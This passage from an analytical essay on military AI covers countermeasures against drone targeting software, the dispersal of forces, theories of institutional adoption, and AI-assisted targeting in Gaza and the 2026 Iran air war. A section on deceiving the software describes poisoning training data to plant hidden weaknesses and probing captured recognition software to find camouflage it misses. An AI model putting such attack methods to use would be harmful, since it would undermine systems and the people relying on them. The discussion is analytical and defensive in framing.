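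Greenwood argues that rivals end an advantage either by copying it or by finding a countermeasure. One countermeasure he cites is the 155 miles of tunnels that the Viet Cong dug at Cu Chi to escape American air power. Only countermeasures count against persistence, however, and the two sides in Ukraine have also copied each other. Russia adopted Ukraine's drone tactics, and Ukraine adopted Russia's cable drones.

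### Deceiving the software

Countermeasures aimed at the AI itself have a much shorter record. The oldest is the decoy. Ukraine built wooden copies of its HIMARS launchers in 2022, and Russia fired cruise missiles at some of them. A decoy that fools a person will usually fool a neural network too, and the network is less likely to detect that the launcher never moves or that no crew comes near it. The objects AI guidance handles best, such as radars and antennas, have regular outlines, which also makes them easier to imitate.

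A network can also miss things that a person would see at once. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to reach a camera system that engineers had trained to detect people. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree, and the system detected none of the eight. It had learned what people look like when they walk. Engineers can correct such a mistake by adding new pictures to the training data, as Ukrainian companies do when Russian camouflage changes, but they first have to discover it.

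Captured drones make this sort of trick easier to design. Because the recognition software in the wrecked Russian drone was unencrypted, Ukrainian engineers could test it on pictures of their own vehicles until they found a paint scheme or cover that it failed to recognise. An army that puts its software on thousands of expendable drones must assume that the enemy will obtain a copy.

The training data is another target. A Ukrainian developer quoted in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) describes feeding an AI two million hours of video. An enemy who could slip altered or wrongly labelled images into that collection might teach the network to ignore a certain marking. Researchers have planted hidden weaknesses of this kind in laboratory networks by altering a small part of the training data. There is no well-documented case from the front in Ukraine, where jamming a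 radio link is far simpler.

Attacks on computing power would affect some systems much more than others. Davis calculates that a drone could carry a powerful data-centre chip and a spare battery, together weighing about 1.5 kilograms, but could run the chip for only about ten seconds. Larger networks therefore run on the ground or in a data centre. They recognise more than a small network on the drone, but an enemy can cut them off by jamming the link or by striking the building or its power supply. The small network keeps working when the link fails, though it is probably easier to fool. Decision-support systems are the most exposed because they combine data from many sources, a dependence Gray warned about.

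The PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, has published calls to train troops in "counter-AI warfare", which means attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. Such articles show what Chinese officers are thinking about, but they are weak evidence of what Chinese units practise or how well it works. Still, a major power that plans to fight AI-equipped forces will probably attack their AI, so the software's success against an enemy who has barely tried to deceive it is a poor guide to how it would perform against one who has made a serious attempt.

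### What the defender gives up

The simplest measure of persistence is the share of the original gain that remains after a given time. An analyst subtracts the old method's current success rate from the new method's, then divides the result by the original gap. Suppose guided drones at first succeeded 75 per cent of the time and piloted ones 15 per cent, a gap of 60 points. If nets and decoys cut those rates to 35 and 10 per cent a year later, the gap would be 25 points, or 42 per cent of the original, and the gain would have failed the one-year test. If heavier jamming instead cut the rates to 60 per cent for guided drones and 5 per cent for piloted ones, 92 per cent of the gain would remain, although both had become less effective.

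Nobody has published the figures needed to judge whether the advantage of AI guidance lasts, which is a serious gap because Ukraine has used it in combat since 2024. Russia's use of similar software counts in favour of AI guidance, but Russia may have adopted it because its own drones also face jamming, regardless of what Ukraine was doing.

A success rate also doesn't measure what the enemy gives up to lower it. The table, drawn mostly from Watling's account, lists some countermeasures used in Ukraine and what each side gives up to use them.

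| Countermeasure | What the defender gives up |
|---|---|
| Jamming drones' radio links | The use of its own drones and radios on the same frequencies |
| Watching the sky | Two soldiers in a section of seven while it moves, three while it holds a position |
| Digging guns in one by one under mesh | Massed fire, with rarely more than ten rounds in one fire mission |
| Bringing out the wounded by ground robot at night | Time, often two to three hours from the robot's arrival to the medical post |
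| Keeping tanks hidden | Most of the tanks' use in attack |

Ukrainian reconnaissance detected 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the whole front between 1 and 24 August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern part alone in May 2023. Russia has since used more tanks, but in planned attacks rather than routinely. A Ukrainian tank commander in Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) keeps his tank hidden under webbing and says armour will not enter an open field.

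Cheap piloted drones therefore pass the persistence test. Their effect has lasted well beyond a year against a capable enemy, both armies have adopted them, and the countermeasures are expensive. The AI that guides some of them may also pass, but the evidence so far does not establish that most of its gain lasts.

### If an army has to stay dispersed

Davis argues that forced dispersal is itself a change in the character of war. An army needs to concentrate its troops to take or hold ground, but concentrated troops now attract the drones that destroy them. He uses two models of combat to explain the problem.

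Around the time of the First World War, Frederick Lanchester described armies that fire continuously at each other. If each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it, then *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the fight, where *A* and *B* are the numbers left on each side and *a* and *b* measure how deadly each soldier is. A force twice as large is therefore four times as powerful, which gives commanders a strong reason to concentrate their forces.

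The naval analyst Wayne Hughes modelled missiles that arrive in salvos instead. In his model, a side's losses in one exchange are the missiles that would hit it minus those it stops, all divided by the hits needed to knock out one unit. If 30 drones would hit a column and the defenders stop 18, the other 12 hit. The column loses 12 vehicles if they are unarmoured trucks that one hit can destroy, but only one if they are tanks with added armour that each take about 12 hits to knock out. This fits Watling's finding that an attacking force breaks down when it loses particular parts, such as mine-clearing vehicles, before it reaches the front. Grouping vehicles adds targets without adding much protection, so Davis concludes that troops must spread out until they have suppressed the enemy's drones, concentrate briefly to take the objective, and then spread out again.

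Dispersal alone has not kept Russian infantry safe. Russia was losing about 1,200 soldiers a day in December 2025, by Ukraine's count, although its assault groups had shrunk to four to six men who moved at night under thermal camouflage, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Dispersion Paradox* (2026). These losses are consistent with Biddle's theory. In his system, dispersed troops still need tanks and artillery to suppress the enemy while they move, and Watling describes the Russian infantry as undertrained and poorly supported.

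Dispersal is also an old trend. The military historian Trevor Dupuy estimated that 100,000 soldiers occupied about 250 square kilometres in the First World War and about 2,750 in the Second, an elevenfold increase. Russia's 700,000 troops, spread along a front of some 1,200 kilometres, occupy about 5,000 square kilometres per 100,000 soldiers if they are deployed 30 kilometres deep, and about 10,000 if they are deployed 60 kilometres deep. That is two to four times the Second World War figure after 80 years, so by this crude measure dispersal has grown less than it did between the world wars. The recent growth is also partly due to having fewer soldiers for the length of the front.

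The better evidence for Davis's view is that armies now struggle to concentrate troops. Biddle's system requires troops to gather at a chosen point as well as disperse elsewhere. If drones permanently prevented them from gathering, part of the system would no longer work, even if casualties were lower.

Some Ukrainian units have found a way to concentrate forces again. Over five to ten days they map the enemy's guns and drone pilots behind a chosen sector, destroy them, and cut the sector's supply routes with mines. They keep FPV drones overhead so that defenders can't move. Then they jam the enemy's drones, which also grounds many of their own, so ordinary artillery covers the assault while tanks and armoured carriers bring in the infantry. Two commanders told Watling that units lost about 5 per cent of their force in successful attacks of this kind on favourable ground and 10 per cent on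 bad ground, against up to 50 per cent in failed attacks by other methods. The comparison favours the method because it sets successes against failures, and Watling acknowledges that the sample is small.

Both armies in Ukraine may also be unusually vulnerable to drones. An article in War on the Rocks quotes Jeremy Black's remark that the age of cavalry "was really the age of bad infantry", and suggests that something similar may be true now. Ukraine has lacked soldiers and shells, and Russia has been careless with the lives of its infantry. An army with plenty of artillery, trained infantry and control of the air might concentrate its forces more easily.

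Davis is right that a weapon can change an army even while the army's losses fall, so casualty counts cannot refute him. His case that the change is permanent is weaker. The Ukrainian attacks suggest that armies can still concentrate their forces, but only briefly, in one sector, and with about a battalion's worth of supporting units behind each attacking company.

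## Do armed forces reorganise around it

Soldiers in Ukraine learned quickly to hide and spread out, but armed forces change their units, doctrine and careers far more slowly. To pass the reorganisation test, a service has to reorganise these around AI and give up something it valued to make room. Ukraine has done something like this for drones, most of which still have human pilots, but no major armed force has yet done it for AI.

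### What adoption costs

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked at the Pentagon, explains the pace of such changes with his adoption-capacity theory. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, which introduces his 2010 book of the same name, a country that wants to adopt a technology needs the money to buy or build it and armed forces that can change how they recruit, train and operate.

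The cost of adopting a military innovation depends mostly on the price of each unit, and is lower when civilian buyers share it. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz expects an organisation to find change harder if it defines its job narrowly, spends little on experiments, or has gone a long time without a lost war or a change of regime. Expensive innovations should favour countries that are already strong. Innovations that require major reorganisation should spread slowly, giving the first country to master them a longer lead.

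Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and a lot of reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs very little, but a group has to reorganise around it. Horowitz rates nuclear weapons as expensive but requiring little reorganisation. That is doubtful for the two superpowers, which both built large new commands to deliver theirs.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, expected some military uses of AI to spread easily and others to meet resistance. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone video automatically, was easy to accept because it threatened no high-status job and left each service working as before. But the Pentagon never funded production of the X-47B, an uncrewed jet that could take off from an aircraft carrier and land on one by itself, which Horowitz attributes to bureaucratic resistance. In 2016 the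 Navy chose instead to develop an uncrewed tanker to refuel the fighters that its pilots fly.

Training a large AI network takes expensive computers, but copying one costs almost nothing, so Horowitz described two possible futures. If military AI stays close to commercial AI, many countries will soon have it and nobody's lead will last. If the most useful systems come out of military laboratories, or need more computing power than most countries can buy, the leaders will keep their advantage longer. He wrote in 2018 that AI in war had not yet reached the stage of the tank's first use in 1916. Software that steers drones into their targets has since passed that stage, and it spread as he expected commercial technology to. Drones on both sides in Ukraine run it on Nvidia computers designed for the civilian market.

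Horowitz's theory is weakest in how it measures an organisation's capacity for change. A reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies argues that he never defines this capacity well enough, which tempts people to conclude that a country had it because it succeeded. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF dispute his use of an organisation's age as one measure of it, and think size is a better guide to flexibility in terrorist groups. Unless researchers measure capacity before they know the outcome, they can blame any failure on a lack of it.

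### Steps from a technology to a new force

Hundley breaks the process into steps, and a would-be revolution can stop at any of them. The table lists what an observer might see at each step, along with one of Hundley's examples of a failed revolution.

| Step | What an observer would see | A failure at this step |
|---|---|---|
| A technology, then a device that does something new | Research results and a working prototype | Nuclear-powered aircraft, 1950s: the engine was too heavy to fly |
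| A system that does a military job far better | Equipment that works in the field, in quantity | Electromagnetic gun, 1970s and 1980s: parts of the barrel wore out, sometimes after every shot |
| An operational concept | Plans and exercises that combine the system with other forces | French machine guns, 1870: crews placed them with the artillery, and Prussian guns with longer range destroyed them |
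| Doctrine and force structure | New manuals, units and career paths, and cuts to older forces | British armour between the wars: exercises went well, but the army kept its traditional regiments |

Purchases and prototypes are evidence only for the first two steps. The later steps are usually easier to see, because supporters of a new method have to argue for it in public and test it in exercises. Hundley also looks for senior officers with conventional careers who sponsor the new method, and for ways for younger officers who practise it to win promotion. An army that promotes its drone and software specialists to general has changed more than one that opens an AI office.

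Equipment is an especially poor guide with AI. As Horowitz points out, a Reaper drone flown by software would look the same from the outside as one flown by a remote pilot. Changes in training, promotion and unit structure are harder to hide.

### The United States

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, issued a strategy that calls for an "AI-first" fighting force, and he accepts in it that this requires more than adding AI to existing ways of working. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) sorts the obstacles into eight kinds, using autonomous drones as the test case. Steckler is a former army aviation officer, and many of the examples come from people who ran the programmes.

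| Barrier | An example |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition networks that run on small devices perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions |
| Culture | In 2016 the general in charge of the army's aviation centre argued against buying many more drones because they would take away from crewed aircraft |
| Bureaucracy | The Replicator drone programme had no budget of its own, so it had to use the services' existing contracts |
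| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk, an older reconnaissance drone, to pay for a better one |
| Industry | One manufacturer says that drones cost 100 times as much to build in the United States, because of limits on Chinese parts in weapons |
| Testing | The Navy cleared the Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter for operations in 2019, six years after its first flight |
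| Integration | In 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthis, a warship's captain put off installing an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire |

Steckler thinks a war with China would lower most of these barriers, since leaders would accept more risk and units would want anything that worked. Factories, parts and training would still take time, and the war might not last long enough for them to catch up. Ukraine's pilots began training on the F-16 soon after May 2023, but the aircraft made no noticeable difference until late 2024 or later, even though it is mature and many air forces already fly it.

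The most detailed example is the army's attempt to pair helicopters with drones. In Iraq in 2006 a task force flew drones alongside Apache attack helicopters. The colonel commanding the aviation brigade said this raised the share of successful missions from 80 per cent to as much as 95. In 2014 the army began putting RQ-7 Shadow drones in the same units as Apaches, to fill a gap left by the scout helicopters it was retiring. It chose the Shadow because it was familiar and an Apache pilot could take control of it from the cockpit.

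The pairing worked badly. The Shadow took a long time to launch, could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle, and needed more attention than the helicopter crews could give. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. The army nevertheless named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. It kept the scheme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

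The army formed mixed units, retired an old helicopter and kept the new arrangement for a decade, which from a distance would have looked like reorganisation. But it fitted the drone into existing helicopter tactics and never worked out what the two could do together that neither could do alone. Infantry brigades had valued the same drone, the Shadow, as a reconnaissance aircraft of their own, so its limits do not fully explain the result. A new type of unit is therefore weak evidence of a revolution unless a new way of fighting comes with it.

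The Pentagon's Replicator programme did not get as far as reorganising forces. In 2023 the Pentagon promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered hundreds, mostly Switchblades, small attack drones that cost about $100,000 each. The units that received these systems got no new doctrine for using them.

The Pentagon has been quicker to buy weapons than to reorganise the units that use them. It has abolished its process for approving requirements and put single executives in charge of groups of programmes. A small firm, SpektreWorks, won a contract in summer 2025 for a cheap attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. The army has opened a three-week course in small attack drones, and the Marines have six courses lasting from two to fifteen days. These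 changes are useful signs, but soldiers in Ukraine say the pilot of a first-person-view drone needs about three months to become even minimally effective.

The United States has reached the stage in Hundley's chain where AI systems are in regular use. One of them, Maven, sped up targeting in the war with Iran. The country is still experimenting with operational concepts and has barely begun to develop new doctrine and force structure. These later changes may be slow, since the army took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

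Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, thinks the delay is good. The army's short-lived nuclear divisions of the 1950s had battle groups too small for long fighting and command posts too scattered to direct them. In the early 2000s the army planned new formations around networked and uncrewed vehicles under a programme called Future Combat Systems. The technology did not mature, and the army cancelled the programme after spending tens of billions of dollars. Plummer would use AI now for intelligence, logistics and office work, and hold back any plan to reorganise the forces until the soldiers who use AI trust it.

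These cases are a good reason not to change a whole army at once, but a weaker reason to avoid small trials, which Plummer also wants. If Germany's first three panzer divisions had failed, most of its army would have been unaffected.

### NATO, Ukraine and Russia

In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, the targeting and planning software that grew out of Project Maven, and it declared the system fully operational in August 2026. This was quick for an alliance. One explanation, from adoption-capacity theory, is that the software requires little change in the member countries' own forces. A headquarters can plan with it and still command the same divisions in the same way.

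European governments have done more to change how they test and buy equipment. Ruzic (2026) reports in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that Britain's minister for defence readiness wants to cut procurement from six years to two, and that German companies send software updates straight to the front in Ukraine. In July 2025 Ukraine invited foreign manufacturers to test their weapons in combat. Most of this happens outside normal purchasing systems, so it could end with the war.

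Ukraine has gone much further. In 2024 it created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems, and many brigades run workshops that repair and modify their own drones. Testing and approving a new uncrewed system took one to two years before 2022 and can now take as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that when something fails, the troops stop using it. Charities buy equipment for particular units within days, and a government programme called Brave1 moves commercial technology to the front in weeks. Developers work close to the units and send them new software during the fighting. Even so, some senior Ukrainian officials at first resisted FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because the drones seemed too crude.

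Ukraine's armed forces have come close to reorganising around drones, but not around AI. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. An army organised around AI would presumably need fewer pilots per drone, and would devote more of its training to people who supervise several machines or keep the software up to date. So far the software has made the pilot's job easier, but units are still built around pilots.

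Russia has also created a branch for uncrewed systems. Ruzic cites the Lancet, a Russian attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000, as proof that constraint can make an armed force adapt faster. Its manufacturer changes the design within weeks of hearing from the crews, and Russia claimed in 2024 that 77.7 per cent of Lancets hit their targets. Ruzic concludes that the American problem is institutional, because US procurement rewards accuracy and reliability over cost per target and speed of change. The Lancet is one success, so it can't show that sanctions helped Russian industry in general. But the speed of the design changes is a real advantage, and American firms have matched it when they worked beside Ukrainian units.

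### China

China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. Chinese writers use "intelligentized" for the stage they expect after "informatized" warfare, which centres on networks and control of information. In the new stage, AI would do much of the sensing, planning and deciding. Some also expect AI to help one side manipulate what the other perceives and believes.

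One example is "dissipative warfare", which Wang Ronghui set out in the PLA Daily in 2023 and again in 2025. It aims to keep increasing disorder in the enemy's armed forces, politics and economy by sensing, deciding and acting faster than the enemy can respond. Ruzic reads this as a plan to exploit the time that Western forces spend on human review and certification. But newspaper essays are not doctrine, and armies publish many ideas they never adopt.

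There is less evidence of change in practice. In March 2026 a group of L30 uncrewed boats patrolled and intercepted together off Zhuhai, but this only demonstrated a system. The Joint Sword-2024B exercise around Taiwan rehearsed a blockade with ships, aircraft, the coast guard and rocket forces, and could have done much the same without AI. In April 2024 China dissolved its Strategic Support Force and created separate forces for aerospace, cyberspace and information support. This reorganised forces around the data and networks that military AI needs, but did not in itself change how combat brigades fight. Ruzic acknowledges that outsiders cannot see how Chinese institutions adopt AI and infers the process from signs like these.

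Daniels (2022), in *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"*, found that neither the United States nor China had changed its military organisation because of AI, and that operational concepts in both countries treated it as an addition to existing methods. Although AI has improved enormously since then and armed forces now use it in combat every day, the finding about organisation still largely holds. Both countries have changed offices, purchasing or support forces, but there is no public evidence that either has rebuilt its main combat units around AI.

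Daniels also listed signs that would point to a bigger change, including dependable ways to test AI at scale and new doctrine to guide training. The United States has gone backwards on testing. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 per cent to the staff of its testing office and 80 per cent to the office's budget. This may get weapons to units sooner, but a captain who doubts an AI update will have less evidence for judging it.

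### The electricity comparison

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, argue that the right comparison for AI is electricity, not the tank or the carrier. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning that it keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and brings its full benefits only when other things change to suit it. Early factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts, with an electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

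Ding and Dafoe expect a technology like AI to affect armed forces in many small ways and to raise what a country's factories can produce, with these changes taking decades. The military use of electricity fits this pattern. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took some fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. By 1914 about half of Britain's battle fleet could fire its guns electrically from a central position. The German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938, and radar became important in the 1940s.

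Few people foresaw where electricity would most change armed forces. Writers around 1900 imagined electric rays that would kill whole armies, but most of the change was in communications. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow the same pattern and bring more benefit in intelligence, logistics and planning than in autonomous weapons.

Ding and Dafoe's other main claim is a reply to Horowitz, who thought commercial technology might narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces because it spreads easily. They argue that electrifying an army takes thousands of skilled people and an industry to supply them, not just the purchase of a dynamo. In 1914 the Russian army had few radios and telephones and too little skill in encryption, so the Germans could follow its orders before defeating it at Tannenberg. Yet Russia had earlier been good at some electrical weapons, and its electric mines had damaged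 two British ships in the Crimean War.

The Lancet may be a modern version of those mines. It shows that a country under sanctions can build one good AI-guided weapon with smuggled parts. But on Ding and Dafoe's theory, whether Russia can spread AI through its logistics, planning and intelligence depends on its civilian industry.

Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that a state that depends on civilian industry gets the most from private experts when it leaves them alone, but then has little control over what they build. They find that the United States first built up AI skills together with companies, then regulated lightly, then built up skills inside government, then regulated strictly, without settling on any of these approaches. In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over the use of AI in domestic surveillance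 and autonomous weapons.

The slow timetable is the weakest part of the theory. Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s and suggest, by analogy with electricity, that its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. This estimate rests on one historical case, and they note some evidence that economies now adopt general-purpose technologies faster. Software is also easier to spread than dynamos, because an army can copy a trained network to a thousand drones overnight and AI can write much of the code that connects it to older systems. But retraining officers and rewriting doctrine may still take as long as they did in 1910, so the delay will probably be shorter than electricity's, though much longer than the time between AI model releases.

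### Can slow change be a change in kind

A technology can transform armed forces gradually, as electricity did with navies. In 1870 an admiral lost touch with a ship once it was out of sight, and its crew aimed each gun separately. By 1945 ships took orders by radio from across an ocean and aimed at targets that only radar could detect. No single year or invention accounts for the difference, but by 1945 a navy still using the methods of 1870 would have been helpless.

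The five tests would have worked badly here. Most individual improvements were too modest to count as a break with the trend, and after twenty years most of the change was still to come. The reorganisation was also easy to miss, because it added skills throughout the forces instead of creating an electrical division. In 1899 Congress merged the US Navy's engineers with the officers who commanded its ships, so that all of them would have to understand machinery. In 1942 Britain formed a corps to maintain the army's electrical and mechanical equipment, and by May 1945 it had 158,000 members.

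Electricity, like the combustion engine, is better described as a condition for several military revolutions than as a revolution itself. Panzer divisions needed radios, and the big-gun battleships of the early 1900s needed electrical instruments to hit anything at long range. AI may turn out the same way. It could then change almost everything armed forces do without being a revolution in military affairs itself, and an observer waiting for an AI version of the panzer division would have little to report. The change would show earlier in the number of software specialists and the ranks they reach.

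### Whether reorganisation explains the delay or excuses it

When a forecast that AI will transform military power fails, its supporters can always say that the armed forces haven't reorganised yet. Economists faced the same problem in the 1980s, when computers were widespread but the productivity statistics showed little gain from them. Some said the gains would come once firms had adapted, and they turned out to be largely right, but supporters of a useless technology could have said the same thing.

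Ukraine is a useful test of whether slow institutions are the main thing holding back fully autonomous drones, because it no longer has those barriers. It approves weapons in weeks, accepts failures, gives crews a direct line to the manufacturers and has a strong incentive to save its soldiers' lives. Yet it is training tens of thousands of pilots rather than fielding fully autonomous drones in large numbers. For small, cheap drones, then, the main obstacle to full autonomy is still technical, and an American reorganisation would not remove it. Larger aircraft can carry better sensors and computers, and Steckler thinks autonomy for them is close, so Ukraine's experience is weaker evidence about them.

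By the same comparison, institutions and industry do explain why American units have so few cheap piloted drones and so little of the software that guides them on the last stretch to the target. Ukraine and Russia have both found that these work, and the United States has had the money and the skills to build them.

A claim about reorganisation is therefore worth taking seriously if it includes a particular change and a particular gain. The army could use two squadrons to test the claim that "Apache squadrons will succeed more often once they have a drone built for the job and tactics written for both". The claim that "AI will transform warfare once institutions adapt" can be tested only if it includes a date. If the twenty-year limit starts with Project Maven in 2017, it ends in 2037. If American combat units, manuals and promotion lists still look much the same by then, the need to reorganise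 will no longer be a good defence of the forecast, except for someone who said beforehand that the change would take as long as electricity did.

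## Do faster strikes win wars: AI targeting in Gaza and Iran

Decision-support software reached combat on a large scale sooner than most other military AI. Its supporters expect it to win wars by shortening the kill chain. At an event held by Palantir, Maven's main contractor, one speaker argued that cutting the chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete (Al-Monitor, 2026). Israel has used such software in Gaza, and the United States used Maven in the air war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. In both wars the software produced targets much faster than people had, but there is little evidence that either war went better as a result.

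### From a sensor to a strike

Before Project Maven, if a satellite photographed a lorry carrying a missile launcher, one analyst might have found the lorry in the image while another checked radio intercepts on a separate terminal and a third looked up which aircraft were nearby. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, estimated that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

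CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the software connects the steps of a strike. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data. Computer-vision networks search the images and video and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. An analyst confirms or rejects the label on a map that also shows friendly forces and civilians. An algorithm then ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit the target, using their distance, fuel and time to strike. A user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors.

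More recently Palantir added a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Operators can ask it questions in ordinary English, and it can look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest plans. It also ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike, according to Air Force Times.

People first confirm what the target is, then decide whether to approve the strike. Whoever approves the strike usually relies on the earlier confirmation. In Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, so that confirmation mattered a great deal. Maven's networks have probably improved since then.

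Many targets come from databases of fixed sites, such as bases and bunkers, rather than from computer vision. Military analysts compile these databases over years. Software can put hundreds of the entries on a strike list within minutes, but an entry can be wrong if the site has changed since its last update.

### Gaza

The Israeli army uses a system called the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) to recommend buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's armed forces until January 2023, said they had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the eleven-day war of May 2021, the software produced 100 a day, and Israel attacked about half of them. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the army reported striking 15,000 targets in 35 days. It had struck 5,000 to 6,000 in the 51-day war of 2014, so the daily rate was now about four times as high.

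Lavender recommends people as targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 people. After the army checked a sample and found that about 90 per cent of those marked had such ties, the officers said, they spent around 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure the target was a man. Commanders accepted the likely deaths of 15 or 20 civilians to kill a junior militant.

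Israel disputes this account, and its army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. The army described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. It has also presented the Gospel as a way to damage Hamas with little harm to people not involved. The two accounts differ mainly on how people used the software. A database for cross-referencing can work as a kill list if officers approve whatever it produces, and Israel has not published the records that would show whether they did.

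If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such ties. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) gives a "false-positive rate" of 10 to 20 per cent. Mackiewicz presumably means the share of marked people who were innocent. Strictly, the term means the share of innocent people whom the system marks, which would be at least 200,000 people in a population of over two million. The 20 per cent figure deserves little weight, because in the same table Mackiewicz blames automation for the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, which investigators attributed mainly to human error.

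The officers' account also suggests that some of the speed came from shortening the human check of each name. At 20 seconds a name, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour a name, it would take 18,500 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. The army could have cut the check to 20 seconds with a handwritten list too, so that part of the gain came from a human decision to accept more mistakes. Commanders also decided how many civilian deaths to allow. The software produced a list long enough for those decisions to affect tens of thousands of people.

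By the ceasefire of October 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 Palestinian dead, without separating fighters from civilians. Israel had killed most of Hamas's senior commanders, but Hamas still controlled part of the territory. Israeli troops rescued eight living hostages, while most of the others who came home alive were freed under ceasefire deals. Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader Israel most wanted, died in October 2024 after an Israeli patrol came across him by chance in Rafah.

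Gaza is a poor test of whether AI targeting improves campaigns, because Israel was fighting a much weaker enemy that hid in tunnels among civilians, and it also sent in a large ground force. Still, Hamas remained in power, as it had after the 2014 war, so there is no sign that carrying out four times as many strikes a day as in 2014 produced a different kind of result.

### Five thousand targets processed, 340 struck

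The air war on Iran is the better-documented case. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's imagery and mapping agency, as saying that computer vision raised the number of targets American forces could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. CSIS traces the claim of a fivefold gain from language models to an unnamed official of the agency in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, so the figure probably comes from one person.

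American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. They hit over 1,000 in the first 24 hours, and after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day. If the official was right, they were using about 7 per cent of their capacity to process targets.

A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, helps to explain the gap. Let *p* be the share of the total time that the improved steps used to take, and *s* the number of times faster those steps have become. Then:

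total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a strike takes ten hours from the first sighting to the explosion, and six of those hours go to finding and choosing the target. Software that makes this part 50 times faster, as the rise from 100 to 5,000 implies, cuts the six hours to about seven minutes. Approval, planning and flying still take four hours, so the whole strike takes 4.12 hours and is about 2.4 times faster. Even if the software found and chose targets instantly, the strike would be only 2.5 times faster.

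The 60 per cent is an illustration, because nobody has published how the time divides. The formula also follows one strike, while a real headquarters handles many at once. The step that can handle the fewest targets limits the daily total. If analysts can process 5,000 targets a day but there are only enough aircraft and missiles to hit 500, the force hits 500, and faster analysis adds nothing. The limit in Iran could have been aircraft, munitions, approvals or a shortage of worthwhile targets. The first day's total suggests that the forces could deliver more than 500 strikes a day for a short time, but they had been able to prepare those strikes in advance.

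CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That is hard to accept as a claim about bombing, given the scale of earlier campaigns. The table combines official totals from several wars, including some collected by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. The totals measure different things, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Campaign | Reported total | Rough daily average |
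|---|---|---|
| Coalition against Iraq, 1991 | 17,000 guided weapons in 43 days | 400 |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 20,000 guided weapons in a month | 650 |
| Coalition against Islamic State, first six months | 3,000 targets | 17 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2014 | 5,000–6,000 targets in 51 days | 110 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2023 | 15,000 targets in 35 days | 430 |
| Israel against Iran, June 2025 | 900 targets in 12 days | 75 |
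| United States against Iran, 2026 | 13,000 targets in 38 days | 340 |

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators that the campaign against Iran had used 13,629 munitions, The Intercept (2026) reports. That is only slightly more than the official number of targets, which may count aiming points rather than separate sites. Either way, American forces used fewer guided weapons a day than they had in Iraq in 2003, although many of the weapons used in Iraq supported troops on the ground. The slow start against Islamic State did not reflect a lack of capacity either, since the same coalition later reported dropping as many as 500 munitions in one day during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa.

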